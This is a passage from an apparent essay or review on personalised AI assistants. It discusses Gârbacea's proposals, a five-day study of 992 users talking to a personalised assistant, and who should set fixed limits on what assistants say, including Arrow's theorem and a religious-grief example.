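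Gârbacea proposes requiring some exposure to other views and asking users whether they want their beliefs challenged, but the paper doesn't test this. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an assistant about relationships on five consecutive days. Some of the assistants used summaries of earlier conversations, some used answers to a survey, and the rest had no personal information. Repeated use accounted for most of the change in how close people felt to the assistant and how useful they found it. But personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information, and the two kinds had different effects. Five days is too short to show whether people's views narrow over months or years.

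### Who sets the limits

Fixed limits raise the opposite worry, that they reimpose one group's values on everyone. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea draws on the theorem to argue against pooled preferences, concluding that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. Gârbacea's own argument makes the worry about fixed limits hard to avoid, because a common set of limits also has to settle conflicting preferences about what the assistant may do.

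Gârbacea answers that limits can be legitimate if they come from open deliberation and people can challenge them, much as a legal system sets rules for citizens who disagree. Companies would publish the limits, and independent auditors would examine the systems. This is reasonable in principle, but it doesn't settle who would take part or how they would resolve disagreements like those among PRISM participants about guardrails.

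The disagreement matters less for some limits than for others. Nearly everyone wants the correct dose of a medicine, for example. But suppose a grieving religious user asks where their mother, who has died, is now. If the assistant may state only what evidence supports, it can't give the answer the user's community would give. If it may answer within the user's faith, someone has to decide which other beliefs deserve the same treatment. Gârbacea's scheme would place this conversation in the middle group, which requires transparency and user control but doesn't determine what the assistant should say.

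A developer can reduce the problem by setting few fixed limits and tying each one to a checkable fact or to harm to other people. Much useful adaptation, such as choosing between paragraphs and lists, may not need contested rules. The comparison between the remaining limits and law is weakest where users disagree with the outcome, because citizens can vote to change a law, but a company's users can usually only complain or switch to another assistant.
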